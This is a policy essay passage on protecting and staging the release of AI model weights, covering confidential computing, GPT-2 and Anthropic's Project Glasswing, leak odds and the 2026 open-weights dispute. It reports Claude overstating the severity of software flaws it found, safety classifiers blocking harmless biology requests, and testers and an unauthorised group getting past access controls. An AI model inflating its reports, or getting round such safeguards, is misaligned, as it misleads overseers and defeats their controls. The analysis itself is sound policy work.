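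Much of the hardware is already on sale. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists AMD and Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 chip as suitable, and says that a protected area could in principle cover a model from training through use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how an owner can run a model on someone else's cloud while protecting the model and its users' requests.

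Secure computing used to be much slower for large models because it relied on ordinary processors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an evaluation in which graphics chips ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast on average. Newer graphics chips can take part in the protected area themselves. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost by running the same work on one server with the protection switched on and off:

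| Work on Nvidia B200 chips | Speed lost to the protection |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip, with improved software | Under 1% |
| Running MiniMax M2.7 on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running MiniMax M2.7 on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Running a model with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |

The losses come mainly from encrypting data and commands that travel between chips, since the calculations run at almost full speed. Judging by the training figure, a developer could also let customers fine-tune a model inside the protected area with a modest loss of speed.

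Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, tested speed but not security, and they did not measure the overhead of attestation or of starting the protected system. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights sit unencrypted in the graphics chip's own memory, where access controls are supposed to stop other programs from reading them. If someone got past those controls and published the decrypted weights, anyone could run the model without a licence key.

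These systems mostly protect model owners who rent computers from a cloud company. Methods for binding a model to a customer's own device are less developed. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using secure hardware to stop people from moving licensed weights between devices, an idea that is new as far as its authors know. TBNet, a system described in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, keeps one part of a model in a device's protected area and the rest outside it, so someone who copied only the unprotected part would have an incomplete model.

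### Why this is supervised access

Distributing Heron as an encrypted copy is closer to offering hosted access than to releasing an open-weight model. A company that runs the copy has the file on its own servers, but the laboratory still decides whether the company can use the model. If the laboratory closes or refuses to renew the key, the company may be left with a file it cannot run. A researcher cannot examine or alter the weights unless the approved program allows it, and a student without suitable hardware cannot use them at all.

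It can still be useful. A hospital could run a medical model on its own premises without sending patients' records to the developer, and the developer would not have to hand over readable weights. But checking for banned uses would reduce the hospital's privacy, because the developer would need a program that inspects the hospital's requests and perhaps reports some of them.

Commercial limits are easier to enforce this way because the developer can check who a customer is before issuing a key. Attestation shows which program is running, but not why someone is using it. Like a hosted service, the approved program could refuse an obvious request for a fraudulent message, but it might miss one that looks like a request for an ordinary business letter.

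The developer also has to choose this approach before it publishes readable weights, because encrypting a later version would not affect the copies people already have.

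## What staged release can and cannot achieve

A developer that doesn't want to encrypt its model can still control access for a while by widening it in steps, for example from a few partners to a public website and then to downloadable weights. Staged release delays the point at which the developer has to rely on the terms attached to published weights, and gives the developer chances to stop before then, but it doesn't make those terms any stronger. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the aim as making time between releases to analyse risks and benefits.

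### Which stages a developer can reverse

| Stage | Can the developer withdraw the model? | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for selected partners | Yes, by closing accounts | Answers that partners have already received |
| Hosted access for everyone | Yes | Answers that anyone has already received |
| Weights for selected recipients | Only if every recipient cooperates | Leaked copies |
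| Public weights | No | All copies |

During a hosted stage, the developer can stop further use of a model, but users keep what they have already obtained from it. A criminal who has used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software will still know about the flaw after his account is closed, and a competitor may already have collected enough answers to distil the model.

Giving weights to selected recipients becomes irreversible as soon as one of them leaks the file, as happened when Meta's LLaMA reached 4chan within a week. Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing its weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, and that research into a model's social effects usually takes several weeks, and sometimes years.

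Purpose restrictions are easiest to enforce while the developer hosts the model. If the university laboratory ran Heron on its own website for six months before publishing the weights, it could charge businesses and close the accounts of people who used Heron to write fraudulent messages. The commercial limit would bring in six months of income without a court having to decide whether copyright covers weights. The safety limit would also work better during those months, but fraudsters could wait and download the model once it was published.

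### GPT-2 in four steps

The first well-known staged release was GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce spam and propaganda, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months.

| Step in 2019 | Size | What OpenAI published or reported with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | The paper describing GPT-2 |
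| May | 355 million | Sample texts from larger versions, and a basic tool for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI could not take back a version once it had released it, so staging protected only the larger versions it had not yet released. In August OpenAI wrote that it might change its plan to publish the largest version because of a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-weight version.

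Some of what OpenAI learned affected its decision. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest version. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

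OpenAI could have learned much of this without publishing anything, because four research organisations had private access to the full-size model. The public releases mainly let it watch how strangers used the smaller versions. It saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no working code or actual cases. This is fairly weak evidence that no misuse occurred, since competent spammers have no reason to announce their methods, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

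The extra time did not solve the problem of detecting machine-written text. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Its November detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the tool to be used alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, an email company that scanned a million human-written messages would flag 50,000, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

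Other people also made the delay less useful. Between OpenAI's August and November releases, two master's students at Brown University trained and published their own replica of the largest GPT-2 model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of another model, Grover, rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used computing worth about $50,000. They argued that withholding the weights could not work if so many people could do the same. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was completing its plan partly to give others a test case of a full staged release.

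Nobody found serious misuse of GPT-2 before or after the final step of its staged release, so we cannot tell whether the delay prevented any. The case does show that a developer can lose control over the timing of a release when somebody else trains a similar model, even if the developer's own weights never leak.

OpenAI chose its partners, so a partner might worry about losing access after publishing embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board". Auditors would then have less reason to soften their findings, and the board could select kinds of users the developer overlooked.

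### The US government's review in 2024

A government could also make staged release compulsory. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, considered this in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). "Dual-use" here refers to powerful models that could serve both civilian and seriously harmful purposes.

Under a mandatory staged release, a developer would give access to more people in steps and evaluate the effects of each step. NTIA also listed bans on publishing certain weights, export controls, and licensing requirements for firms that receive weights. Under such a licensing requirement, the duty to comply would come from the government, whereas the licences on Hugging Face depend on a file that might get lost. NTIA also described separate rules for who may run a model, fine-tune it, or build it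 into other products.

NTIA recommended none of these restrictions at the time. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, and it wanted to preserve the option of restricting some classes of weights later. That option is useful only for models that developers have not yet published. If a government waits for proof of harm from a downloadable model, it can restrict the model's successor, but it will be too late to restrict most copies of the original.

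### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a more cautious staged release in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

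All of them used a hosted model, so Anthropic kept the weights. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group still gained access soon after the launch, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks. Anthropic could end this kind of access once it identified the route.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, for a total of around 200. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a general release would need safeguards that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and described its safeguards as robust enough. This change of position within a week shows why critics might want somebody other than the developer to decide when a model is ready for the next stage,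 though it doesn't prove that the release was premature.

Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a reward programme, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way round the classifiers and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Approved security organisations can use Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted. Since October they have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

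Under this arrangement, the company hosting the model can restrict what it is used for in a way that it couldn't after releasing the weights. If someone wants to look for flaws in a hospital's software, for example, the company can check that the person works for the hospital before lifting a safeguard, and can monitor their use afterwards. Anthropic requires all requests to these models to be stored for 30 days, partly so that it can detect attacks spread over many conversations.

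Access at the reversible stage has also been withdrawn in practice. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including that of its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic later restored access.

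### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic and its partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, and Mozilla had fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 75 of them. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't write fixes fast enough.

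The pace had not improved much by September, according to a check of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. He counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). That comparison is a little unfair, because people had not yet checked or reported most of the findings. Of the roughly 2,300 that maintainers had received, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, about 9% were marked as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two totals.

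Garrity also found that Claude tended to overstate the severity of its findings. Of the findings that maintainers had also assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without releasing the details.

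A staged release helps only to the extent that defenders can use the extra time. If the restricted stage reveals flaws faster than anyone can repair them, many known flaws will remain when it ends. Even then, the stage gives big companies a useful head start, because they can assign staff to work on their own code. The partners would have had much less to work with if they had received only a warning.

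### How long before a leak

A developer that gives the weights themselves to partners faces a risk that grows with every recipient. Suppose the university laboratory builds a version of Heron that is good at finding software flaws and sends the file to selected security teams. Each team has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any month, and the teams' chances are independent. With n teams, the chance that nobody has leaked it after t months is

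P(no leak) = 0.999ⁿᵗ

With 10 teams for a year, the exponent is 120 and the result is about 89%. With 200 teams, the exponent is 2,400 and the result is about 9%.

| Teams with the weights | No leak after 6 months | No leak after a year | When a leak becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 89% | After almost 6 years |
| 50 | 74% | 55% | After about 14 months |
| 200 | 30% | 9% | After about 3½ months |

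Each team in this example would have a 98.8% chance of keeping the file safe for a year, but the laboratory needs all of them to succeed, and a single leak is permanent. Halving each team's risk through better vetting would help about as much as halving the number of teams. With that vetting, 200 teams would have about a 30% chance of no leak in a year, the same as 100 teams without it.

The 0.1% figure is an assumption, and the true rate probably varies a lot, because famous models attract more thieves and a bank guards its files better than a student does. The leaks also may not be independent. If all 200 teams stored Heron with the same cloud company, and the only risk was a 0.1% monthly chance of a break-in there, the chance of no leak in a year would be 98.8% regardless of the number of teams. In reality, teams face both shared and separate risks.

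The calculation doesn't apply directly to Project Glasswing because Anthropic gave none of its members the weights. Membership grew from about 50 organisations to 200, which created more accounts that an outsider might break into, but Anthropic could close a compromised account and continue the project.

### How long before a rival releases something similar

A perfectly kept secret also loses its value once somebody else publishes a similar model. People usually discuss this in terms of the open-weight lag, the time between when an ability appears in the best closed models and when it appears in a model anyone can download.

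Recent estimates of the lag are short but rough. In June Anthropic expected many other companies, including some that would keep their weights private, to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers to "within a few months" of American ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, updated in October, cites researchers who think China's use of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States.

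Kimi K3 provides a rough check on the lag. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes it as approaching the performance of the best American models. Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July, just under 16 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), an article on the technology blog Techdirt, says K3 was "not quite as good" as the leading models. If its hacking skills were also weaker, the lag in hacking was longer than 16 weeks. A single figure for the lag can mislead, because a model that is only a month behind in writing programs can be a year behind in breaking into them.

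Leaks and competing models both limit how much delay a staged release can provide. With 10 teams, a competing model would probably appear long before a leak. With 200 teams, a leak would more likely come first if a competitor needed six months or longer. In either case, the laboratory should plan for a delay of months, which may be enough to fix an important browser but not to replace the old equipment in a water plant.

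Delaying release by months helps a developer more when the restriction is on commercial use, as with AlphaFold 3, than when it is for safety. A delay for safety helps in the long run only if somebody uses the time to prepare. The developer can also use the time to decide what to leave out of the public version, but filtering the training data means training another model.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

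The release of K3 turned these questions into a political dispute. News reports in July said the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". None of the first signatories sold access to a leading closed model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI signed within days, and a later version lists more than 200 organisations, but Anthropic did not sign.

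The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They don't think this justifies a ban. They argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that many independent researchers can find more weaknesses in a model than its developer can alone. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model would have kept it when Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

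Three days later Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities a public good. But he thinks open-weight models can carry a higher risk than closed ones because developers can't easily add safeguards to them, monitor their use or withdraw them. He wants compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wants tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China and action against large-scale distillation.

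Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about who gains more from wide access. In computer security, a defender can use a model to find a flaw and release a fix. In biology, he fears, an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a vaccine would take years to develop and deliver. If he is right, giving both sides the same model at the same time helps the attacker. The signatories' argument is strongest for software, but the slow repairs in Project Glasswing suggest that even there defenders need more than access to a good model.

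The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that people who have only the weights can test a model, but need the training code and information about the data to study it fully. Outside researchers are therefore less able to check an open-weight model than the letter's comparison with open-source software implies.

Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when there are more models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers when free ones improve. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means using fear of AI to obtain rules that suit the company. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks thinks Anthropic wants regulation so strict that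 only Anthropic could easily comply. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies would benefit from greater scrutiny of open models.

Masnick argues that Anthropic's denial is misleading because restricting chips and distillation would remove much of what makes open-weight models good. He compares distillation to learning by observation and rejects the claim that it is theft. He makes a fair point about the likely effect on Chinese developers, but it is less convincing as evidence that Anthropic wants to ban open weights in general, since Anthropic's testing proposal covers its own models and exempts weaker ones. Each company's argument matches its commercial interest, but that doesn't settle whether the argument is true.

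### Who bears the cost

Critics often say that restrictions burden honest people most, because criminals ignore them. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, considers Anthropic's security concerns credible but doubts that limiting access would stop sophisticated attackers. It points to lawful work that depends on open models, such as analysing confidential data and running authorised tests of a client's security. Amodei accepts a version of this argument. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

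The criticism is strongest for rules that work only if people obey them, including most licence terms. It is weaker for a hosted stage, where a blackmailer who ignores the rules would still have to steal the weights, get around the safeguards or find another model.

Those safeguards still burden honest users. Fable 5's classifiers act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic initially sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. A biochemist would therefore meet the restriction every day, even if a novelist might never notice it. Anthropic admits that the classifiers sometimes catch harmless requests and has offered some researchers a version without the biology safeguards. A small laboratory in a poor country might find it harder to apply for that version than a large drug company would.

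Compulsory testing would put the burden on developers instead of users, at least for models that pass. It would also add a stage before the irreversible release of the weights, when an authority other than the developer could stop the release if the law gave it that power. But an American authority could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that failed an American test. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to it for biological weapons because they would endanger China too.
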